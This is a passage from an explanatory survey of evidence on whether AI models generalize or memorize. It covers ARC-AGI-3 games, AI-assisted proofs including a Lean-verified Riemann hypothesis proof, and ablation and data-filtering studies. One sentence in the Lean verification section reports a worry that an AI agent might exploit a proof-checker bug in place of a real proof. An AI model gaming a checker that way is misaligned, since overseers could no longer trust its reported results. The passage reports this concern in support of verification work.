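Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. Under the Standard harness, it chose which notes to carry forward and wrote them in a compact notation it made up for each game. In a game called s5i5, the player changes the lengths of colored mechanisms, and the notes refer to each color by its number. One plan, `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, lists three changes to two mechanisms in order. Other notes match each operation to the coordinates of the button that performs it. In a different game, a note records the turn, the player's position, the direction the player is facing, and that the player is carrying nothing.

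This kind of notation resembles computer code and surely owes something to training on code. But the model could not have learned from training text which button rotates which part of a hidden game, unless the game had leaked. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports similar behavior in July, when Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

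When Astra could also run code, it built tools. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what it saw. These programs ran in a separate harness called PRO-LONG, so their results aren't part of the 99.9% score.

Written rules alone don't prove that a model understands a game, since Opus 4.7 also wrote rules, some of them wrong. The number of actions is better evidence. In the maximum-effort run with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Random moves could not produce this result, because the designers had checked that random play almost never completes a level after the first.

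Before the launch, ARC Prize hypothesized that models might eventually solve the games but would need many more actions than people to explore them. But it now observes that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

### Practice on similar games

A model could also have learned to play such games during training. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and gives the example of training on many generated games that look like those in ARC-AGI-3. This would not be hard, because the games are small programs that run at 1,000 frames a second and automatically detect when the player has won, which is the kind of feedback that reinforcement learning needs. A developer could write thousands of similar games without seeing any of the hidden ones.

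ARC Prize intends its official leaderboard for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark, but it can't inspect the training of closed models. Its report on Astra doesn't discuss whether the model was prepared this way. ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and says it isn't claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's July report doesn't discuss the problems used in training either. It cites GPT-5.6 Sol's success at other games, including a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. Success at Slay the Spire 2 is weak evidence of learning from scratch, because the game is a sequel and people have written a great deal about the original.

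The results list shows that skill at the still puzzles does not guarantee skill at the games.

| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Grok 4.6 | August | 67.1 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7 | 2.55 |

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small is only two points behind Sonnet 5.5 on the puzzles but 70 points behind on the games. Some of this could come from the harness, since the list doesn't give the test conditions, which were certainly part of the reason for GPT-5.6's low score. The tasks also differ. A puzzle presents all its evidence at once, whereas a game player has to decide what to try, remember the results over many moves, and find out what counts as winning. The scoring adds to the difference, because a model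 loses at most one point for a wrong puzzle answer but loses points for clumsy exploration even on the game levels it completes.

Practice on generated puzzles would also produce this pattern, because it would raise ARC-AGI-2 scores without improving a model's ability to explore. If that happened with the weaker models, the strongest models' ARC-AGI-3 scores could likewise come from practice games added by their developers, though there is no public evidence that developers added any.

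A direct leak of the hidden games is less likely but possible. Testing a commercial model means sending the semi-private games through its developer's servers, and ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk that they could leak. The fully private games avoid this risk because competition entries run without internet access. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It used an open model that tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. The model's weights were never trained on the test games, although one submission switched, after six hours, to weights from reinforcement learning.

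The competition entries were built for this benchmark, so their success is not generalization to something their developers had never considered. It does show that open models can work out many unseen games without any leak. The rules of the individual games were therefore most likely new to Astra, which learned them while playing. It is unknown whether Astra had also practiced learning games of this type. If it had, the result would be less impressive as a test of adapting to a new kind of task, but the model would still have had to discover each game's rules for itself.

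All 135 games are also small closed worlds with fixed rules, and a designer knew the solution to each in advance. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

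## Mathematical problems that nobody had solved

Unlike a designed game or an olympiad question, an open problem in mathematics has no known solution, so a model that solves one can't have copied the answer from its training text. This makes open problems a very strong control for contamination, as long as they really are open.

### Ten problems that were already solved

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that tracks them. Weil deleted his post after Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers by searching the literature.

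Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it doesn't show whether a model can solve a problem itself. TechSpot reports that AI companies have faced criticism more generally when their systems reproduced existing mathematics.

Any claim that a model solved an open problem therefore needs a search for earlier solutions, ideally by someone who knows the field. The search has to cover results stated in different terminology and more general theorems that include the problem as a special case, since these are the mathematical counterpart of semantic duplicates. It is most reliable for famous problems. A solution to a minor Erdős problem can go unnoticed for decades, but a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis would hardly have escaped attention. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

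### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum has a finite value when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and a standard method extends the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. It also has infinitely many other zeros, and the hypothesis is that they all have a real part of 1/2.

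The zeros determine how far the primes can stray from their expected distribution. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, and there are 78,498, so the error is 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any x above 2,657 is less than

√x · log x / (8π)

which is about 550 when x is one million. Before the proof, nobody could rule out much larger errors for very large x.

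### What Alpöge guided and what Claude found

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that his timeline starts on October 6, with a result OpenAI released that day, and ends on November 16.

The argument comes from a method Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields, where arithmetic involves only finitely many numbers. To show that a curve has few points, the method constructs a polynomial that is zero at each point with high multiplicity, meaning it is zero several times over, as (x − 3)² is at x = 3. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 is zero ten times over at each point, there can be at most 100 points. Multiplicity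 has no obvious meaning for the whole numbers, so the method did not apply to Riemann's original problem.

Alpöge writes that he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and that he guided the work to a comparable situation for the real problem. Claude then proposed a way to imitate multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry functions with certain symmetries from one setting to another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, or about a million when X is a trillion. Alpöge says that from there Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

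This is Alpöge's own account, and his employer had gone public the day before. But he admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, and it is hard to see how he could have supplied those parts himself. His guidance still seems to have been necessary. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the proof differs from other recent AI results in this respect. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, and only indirectly of what the model can do alone.

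### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules, so nobody has to understand the proof to know that it is valid. The day after the announcement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met four criteria.

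First, the formal statement had to be the right one. Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined that definition carefully. The code also had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. Two separate tools then confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Finally, several independent checkers had to accept the proof.

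Using several checkers mattered because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such programs during 2026, as *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked to, but he had just built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof.

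*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein's checks also confirmed this version.

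The proof is correct, and no earlier proof was available to copy. The closest candidate is a draft of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Masullo had shared the draft with other mathematicians months before, but it became public only hours after Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz describes it as a distinct approach that Masullo himself says is far from ready.

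### How much of the proof is old

Lean can't show where the ideas in a proof came from. The best guide so far is the proof's structure, which *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides into three stages:

1. Number theory gives an upper limit on certain sums over primes. The limit is only slightly larger than √x, and it holds throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line.
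2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would make the sums exceed this limit. If its real part were 0.6, for example, it would cause swings of roughly x^0.6. At a trillion, x^0.6 is about 16 million, while √x is one million.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so if there are none to its right, there are none to its left.

The second and third stages use well-understood methods, and all the difficulty is in the first. The first stage also uses tools that number theorists developed over decades, including theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory. Because the Lean code depends only on Mathlib and adds no axioms, it must also contain a proof of every published theorem it uses that Mathlib lacked. Some of its 17 million lines therefore formalize existing mathematics.

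It is unknown whether the first stage also contains a new method. With help from three AI systems, Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide that derives the hypothesis from one main inequality. The guide reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. So the part that people can now follow is mostly familiar, and anything new is probably in the rest. Williams also thinks it is too early to say whether the proof offers ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard went further, saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

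In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof has to give people insight, and that this one does not. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it has little bearing on contamination, because the Lean code establishes a result that no training text established, whether or not it counts as a proof.

### Results with less guidance

OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, released on October 6, is a useful comparison because people have worked through it. The hypothesis is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the real parts of the zeta function's zeros never exceed some fixed number below 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one revealed hidden connections between old ones. Alexander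 Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

The paper lists no human authors, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that nobody steered the model as closely as Alpöge steered Claude. An OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the missing names, told Quanta Magazine that the paper was the work of everyone at the company.

Experts made a similar assessment of OpenAI's first widely noticed result, from May 2026. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the model disproved his conjecture about the answer. The mathematician Tim Gowers said that it used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human deserved credit for the solution itself.

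Most human proofs combine definitions, lemmas and methods that other people developed, so the recombination described in both comments doesn't show that the models contributed nothing of their own. In March 2026, Terence Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. He counted such a connection as a breakthrough in its own right. Experts who had spent their careers on these methods had not found the connection used in the quasi-Riemann proof.

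These solutions count as de novo generalization because they were absent from the training data and had to be worked out. They are not yet evidence that a model can create a new method or field, which would take a proof that experts have understood and can't trace to existing techniques. They also don't show what a model could discover without the results that led up to the problem, which is closer to the question of whether a model could arrive at relativity from older physics.

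### An earlier attempt that failed

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%, drawing on decades of earlier research.

The staff member, Jarred Sumner, is not a mathematician and mostly told the model to keep going, according to the software company MindStudio. Sixty copies of Claude produced 31 million tokens and tried about 650 approaches that failed before one worked. Sumner can't have supplied the number theory, so this result is better evidence than the November proof of what the model could do by itself. Andrew Sutherland of MIT took the result as a sign that AI can do interesting research and not only solve the specific problems people give it.

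August is a poor control for measuring what Alpöge contributed in November, because he started with ideas that OpenAI published in October, and the model and the amount of computation may also have been different. A proper comparison would use the same model and starting material with an expert, with a non-expert, and with no person involved.

### Selection and search

Companies announce successes far more often than failures. Quanta Magazine counts 377 results in OpenAI's October 6 release and Williams counts 706, but neither figure includes the problems that the models failed to solve. Producing 377 results would be a 38% success rate if the models tried 1,000 problems, but less than 0.4% if they tried 100,000. A single genuine solution proves that a model can solve such a problem, but measuring how reliably it does so requires the full list of attempts.

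Selection also affects which problems people hear about, since AI might solve only the famous problems that happen to suit it. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis because people had named it in advance as a test of advanced AI, as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Shortly before the proof, a group of forecasters also gave only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. It is still one problem, though, and nobody outside the companies knows how many equally famous problems they have tried their models on.

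The amount of search matters too. Suppose a model had one chance in 650 of finding a proof on each independent attempt. Over 650 attempts, it would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 1/650)⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 63%

A company that reported only the successful attempt would make the model look far more capable than it was on any one try. This resembles the problem with pass@k, except that luck will practically never produce a long valid proof. Heavy search therefore doesn't mean that the model recalled the proof, but it does make the result less impressive by Chollet's standard of efficiency.

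Few companies give figures as detailed as those for August. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to reach their solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The time alone is a poor measure of how much they searched, because a thousand agents can try far more in 88 hours than one can. Awan also stresses the earlier human research, which led to a dispute over credit.

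### A subject with an automatic referee

Search on this scale works only if something can identify the one good attempt among hundreds of bad ones. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that in July 2026 Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a model already available to the public, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that if a certain expression built from the derivatives of a set of polynomials is a nonzero constant, other polynomials can always undo them. Mathematicians had failed for decades to find a counterexample, but checking one can take only routine algebra, such as computing the derivatives and showing that two different inputs give the same output.

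Lean checks longer arguments and rejects any step that doesn't follow. An agent can use the result to repair a proof, and a developer can use it as a reward in reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which would include much of programming and AI research.

Most work lacks the quick and certain feedback that mathematics provides. Williams suggests that models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Testing a model on an open problem controls for whether the answer was in the training data, but it can't separate a general ability to reason from one that depends on this kind of feedback. To do that, researchers would need equally new problems in fields such as history or law, where experts may disagree about whether an answer is right even after reading it.

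## Removing chosen sentences from the training text

A model's success on an open problem doesn't show which training texts it needed. Ablation tests this directly. Researchers train one model on a full corpus and a second model, in the same way, on the corpus with some text removed. They then give both models the same test. Most of the experiments so far compared one model's scores on two sets of questions, and one set might have been harder. In an ablation the questions are the same, so any difference beyond chance must come from the change in the training text.

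### One document, with and without

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a measure. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who wrote GSM1k.) The counterfactual memorization of a training document x is

mem(x) = mean accuracy on x of models trained with x − mean accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. Suppose models trained on a soup recipe predict 80% of its tokens correctly, and models not trained on it predict 22%. The recipe's score is the difference, 0.58. If the figures for a notice about stock options are 90% and 86%, its score is only 0.04. These accuracies are invented, but Zhang and colleagues measured the same two scores for a real recipe and a real notice. The notice scored low because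 the corpus contained many others written from the same template, so a model could predict it without having seen it.

One pair of models is not enough to measure this, because randomness in training makes two runs differ even on identical data. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three corpora, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 models had therefore trained on each document and 300 had not, so the researchers could score every document with the same 400 models.

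A low score does not prove that a model generalizes. Among documents with near-copies elsewhere in the corpus, those with more copies tended to have lower scores, because the models trained without a given document had usually trained on a copy of it. An ablation meant to test generalization therefore also has to remove equivalents of the chosen text.

The measure also takes a lot of computation. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, had to retrain a model 50 times to measure 50 passages. They propose a substitute that needs less computation. It checks whether the end of a passage is probable only after its own beginning or after many other beginnings too. For example, a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" may just be using a common placeholder name. The substitute had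 a correlation of 0.71 with the original measure. By this test, 55% to 90% of the passages that a standard method counts as memorized by the largest Llama and OPT models in the study were just common text.

### "A beautiful five days"

English usually puts a number before an adjective, as in "five beautiful days", and doesn't allow "a" before a plural noun. "A beautiful five days" breaks both rules, yet English speakers accept it. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether a model could learn this rare pattern without seeing any examples of it.

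Misra and Mahowald used a corpus of about 100 million words, which a person could realistically encounter while growing up. They searched it by part of speech and found 2,448 examples of the pattern, in about 0.02% of the utterances. They removed all of those utterances, repeated some of the other text to keep the total amount the same, and trained small models from scratch.

The test used 2,027 new examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable. It compared each one with four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The model got an example right if it gave the correct version the highest probability, after a correction for each version's length and how common its individual words are.

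Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% right, and models that had seen no examples got 47%. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald's figure for chance, 6.25%, is too low because it treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. Even so, 47% is far above both figures, and simple models that only count sequences of two or four words scored zero.

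The search might have missed some examples. To see how much this could matter, Misra and Mahowald added 300 phrases with a scrambled word order to the training text, far more than they thought they had missed. The models hardly got better at the scrambled order, so a few hundred missed examples probably don't explain the 47%. In another run, they replaced every example with an ungrammatical version like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text scored 37% on the ungrammatical order and about 43% on the real pattern, which they had never seen.

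Something else in the corpus must have helped the model learn the real pattern. Misra and Mahowald tested several candidates by removing each in turn, along with the pattern.

| Removed text | Example | Instances | Effect on the unseen pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" and similar words before adjective, number and noun | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a couple" and so on before a plural | a few plums | 55,373 | Large |
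| The same, plus plural measurements treated as singular | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 | Large |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" | – | 571,874 | Large |
| Random text without any of these patterns | – | 571,874 | Small |

Removing phrases that treat a plural measurement as one thing, such as "a few days" and "six months is", made new examples of the "a beautiful five days" pattern 36.5% less probable on average. This makes sense, because the removed phrases show that English can treat a group of days or months as a unit, which is also what lets "a" precede "beautiful five days". Removing far more text at random lowered the probability less, so the loss of data alone can't be the cause.

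The fourth row suggests a less impressive source of the models' success, the kinds of words that usually follow "a" or "an". In the full corpus, adjectives are about 15 times as likely as numbers to follow them, which favors "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". The models evidently used this statistic, but it can't have been enough by itself. It doesn't indicate whether the phrase needs a number, and the word-counting models failed the test completely.

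The models learned a pattern that was absent from their training text by recombining similar patterns that were present, and Misra and Mahowald could identify which ones. They also found that direct examples still helped a great deal, and that removing the similar patterns made much less difference when the corpus contained the pattern itself.

Models do not learn other patterns so well when examples are removed from the training text. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed four grammatical patterns from corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens. One was the use of words like "anymore", which fits in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". Their largest model chose the right sentence in 86% of pairs when trained on the full corpus, but in only 54% when trained without the pattern, where guessing would give 50%. In the larger runs, accuracy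 fell to about chance or below for three of the four patterns.

The difference probably comes from the choice of patterns. Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose patterns likely to depend on specific examples. A model can recombine familiar parts, but it must first have learned those parts. Removing normal uses of "anymore" leaves little evidence of how the word behaves, whereas removing every phrase that combines "a", "beautiful", "five" and "days" still leaves each of those words common in the corpus.

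### Estimating a removal without retraining

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which relatives mattered. Influence functions offer a way to search for them. They estimate how removing one document would change a model's output, without training the model again:

influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Each g is a gradient, which lists how much a small increase in each weight would change the log probability of the answer or the document. H, the Hessian, describes how quickly the loss over all the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

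For example, a model might have only two weights, with gradients of (3, 1) for the answer and (2, −1) for the document, and resistances of 2 and 1. The influence is then 3 × 2 / 2 + 1 × (−1) / 1 = 2. The positive value means that training on the document made the answer more probable, so removing the document should make the answer less probable. Real models have far too many weights to compute H exactly, so researchers approximate it.

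Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* to look for indirect evidence of 15 grammatical patterns in a Wikipedia corpus. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and ranked the rest by influence. They then removed the top 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained. For every pattern and in all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

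This confirms that the estimates pick out sentences that matter, but some of those sentences are fairly direct examples of the pattern being tested. One test checks whether a model prefers "this sketch" to "this sketches". The influential sentences included "It is not positioned to compete with those products", where "those products" follows the same rule. The filter missed this sentence because it checked only for nouns that appear in the test. The largest losses also tended to be on patterns that the models had barely learned in the first place.

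### Answers for facts, methods for calculations

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied influence functions to much larger models, the 7-billion-weight and 35-billion-weight versions of Cohere's Command R. They ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 questions that required calculation. A typical factual question was about the height of the tallest mountain. The calculations were short arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations.

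If a model retrieves its answers, documents containing those answers should rank near the top by influence. The table shows the share of questions for which the researchers found the answer in the 500 most influential documents.

| Model | Factual questions | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For the calculations, the influential documents often showed a method. A page of JavaScript, for example, computed a slope as (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). Documents that explained how to find a slope were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different. This was mostly not true of factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned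 and applied general procedures instead of retrieving solutions.

The missing answers are weaker evidence for this than the shared methods. Ruis and colleagues searched part of their sample to check that it contained answers to the calculations. They found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions but a complete answer to only one. The sample held only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data, so most complete answers may not have been in it. They also consider the opposite explanation, that the models rely on rare documents that the sample missed. They think this unlikely because the highly ranked documents were so clearly relevant, and because similar-looking questions that needed no calculation mostly lacked the shared pattern of influence.

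If the conclusion is right, it counts against the idea that models answer even simple sums by looking them up. The models would still depend on their data, because the formula for a slope was in the training text, sometimes as working code, and Spiesberger and colleagues might count a page containing it as a semantic duplicate. But the models could apply the method to new numbers, at least for school mathematics.

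*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment that added procedures to the training data instead of removing them. Models trained first on abstract, algorithm-like data later learned more effectively from language, code and mathematics. This fits the idea that procedures carry over between kinds of material, and across a wider range of material than Ruis and colleagues could show with their three kinds of calculation.

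### Filtering out a whole subject

Developers have a practical reason to run larger ablations, since they want models to lack certain dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology that someone might misuse. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

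Multiple-choice tests can hide the effect of filtering, because a model may guess well from the form of the options. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the biology test, where random guessing would score 25%. So O'Brien and colleagues also used questions in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on these questions, and their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably drop.

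The filtered models had lost the facts, but they could still answer such questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They must have learned from other text how to use what they read about the subject. This is a weakness of filtering as a safety measure, but it is also good evidence that specific knowledge and in-context learning depend on different parts of the data.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) got a similar result with medicine. After filtering, their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two medical exams but did as well as unfiltered models on other subjects, including biology. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, the largest filtered model needed about 30 times as much computation when the filter removed whole documents, and over 7,000 times as much when it removed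 individual medical tokens wherever they occurred.

Narrower removals have much smaller effects on the facts a model learns. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact it would otherwise have learned, such as Warsaw and Poland. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. This drop understates the damage. The filtered model lost 261 of the roughly 660 facts the full model had learned, but it gained about 160 others, apparently because the removal weakened competing answers. With less text about Warsaw, for instance, a model is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

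Even so, the filtered model kept most of the facts stated in the removed sentences. Some sentences probably escaped the filter because they used other names for the same things, and a model can sometimes guess a common answer. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) also found that the obvious documents don't fully explain what a model knows. The study saved money by starting from a partly trained model, editing the next batch of documents so that the two halves of a fact no longer appeared together, and repeating only that stretch of training.

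### Small models and leaky filters

A filter that misses a little text can leave an ability in place. According to Rathi and Radford, GPT-2 picked up basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a line of French. Some researchers therefore prefer to remove too much. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes a filter for words like "himself" that deletes any sentence with at least two nouns or pronouns before such a word, whether or not the sentence is relevant. But removing more text makes it harder to tell which part of it mattered.

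Influence functions avoid retraining, but their estimates are rough. The theory behind them assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error, and training of large models usually stops well before that. Sindlinger and colleagues checked the estimates against patterns whose source they knew from retraining. For their largest model, the share of the ten most influential sentences that contained the pattern ranged from 30% to 86%, depending on the pattern, even with the best method. For facts, the share was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences were more loosely relevant, such as those that mentioned Paris but not France. Influence functions can therefore suggest which documents matter, but only retraining can show what happens without those documents.

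Retraining is practical only for small models. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models of 67 million weights each, which took about 5,700 GPU hours. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took 47 days to train before post-training, so 270 such runs, one after another, would take nearly 35 years. The strongest commercial models probably require even more computing, and no developer has published an ablation of one.

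It is unclear how far the small-scale results apply to frontier models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which suggests that scale doesn't make up for missing text. But their largest model was tiny by 2026 standards, and Ruis and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models drew on text more abstractly related to the task. A frontier model might therefore recover more from distantly related text than the models in these experiments could.

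Ablation also requires researchers to identify the relevant text. That is feasible for a grammatical pattern or a medical term, but nobody could list every document that might teach a model to plan or to check its own work. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the entire training corpus themselves, but in practice the model then learns about a much simpler world.

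## Models trained on small artificial worlds

In an artificial world, researchers choose the rules and a program generates all the training data from them. Because the researchers know exactly what the training data contains, they can hold back a case and be certain that it is new to the model. Removing text from a natural corpus can't guarantee this.

### Fitting lines from examples

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how many tasks a model must practice before it can learn new ones from its prompt. Each prompt contained up to 16 examples of a point x, which is a list of eight numbers, and a target y:

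y = w · x + noise

The eight hidden weights w define the task and stay the same throughout a prompt. The model has to predict each y from the examples before it. The researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks from a bell-shaped distribution and trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on those tasks alone. They then tested the transformers on new tasks from the same distribution.

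In such a simple world, they could work out the best possible predictions in advance. A solver that has memorized the M training tasks should average their weights according to how well each task fits the examples so far:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that task i would make on those examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This Bayesian average gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, but it can only blend tasks it has stored. A solver prepared for any task from the distribution should use ridge regression instead:

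ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X contains the points, y contains their targets, and I is the identity matrix. The training tasks do not appear in this formula.

An invented example with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks have weights of 1 and 3, the new task has a weight of 1.8, and σ² is 0.25. The prompt contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 1.8 and x = 2 with y = 3.6. The squared errors add up to 3.2 for the first training task and 7.2 for the second, so the Bayesian average assigns nearly all the probability to the first and estimates 1.00. Ridge regression gives 9 / 5.25, or 1.71. More examples would bring the ridge estimate closer to 1.8 and the Bayesian average even closer to 1.

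With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the Bayesian average and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found where this change happens by training on more prompts without adding tasks. The extra training made the model more like the Bayesian average when the number of tasks was below a threshold, and more like ridge regression when it was above. The threshold was between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks.

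This is surprising because the training objective favored memorizing the tasks. At 2¹⁵ tasks, a standard run of 128 million prompts covered each task about 3,900 times. The Bayesian average would still have had a slightly lower training error than the solution the model learned, but a much higher error on new tasks.

The Bayesian average had the same 32,768 tasks to draw on and did significantly worse than the transformer, which suggests that the transformer was not just relying on each new task having a close neighbor among them. The threshold also only roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of weights, from eight to 16 and then to 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks would grow exponentially.

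The experiment is the clearest demonstration that a model can learn a general method from varied but finite data, but its range is narrow. The test tasks, which Raventós and colleagues call "fundamentally new", were all linear and came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so a model that passed might still fail to fit a curve. The researchers point out that nobody knows how to divide a language corpus into tasks and count them. The threshold therefore can't be used to predict which skills a large language model has learned in general form.

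### General first, memorized later

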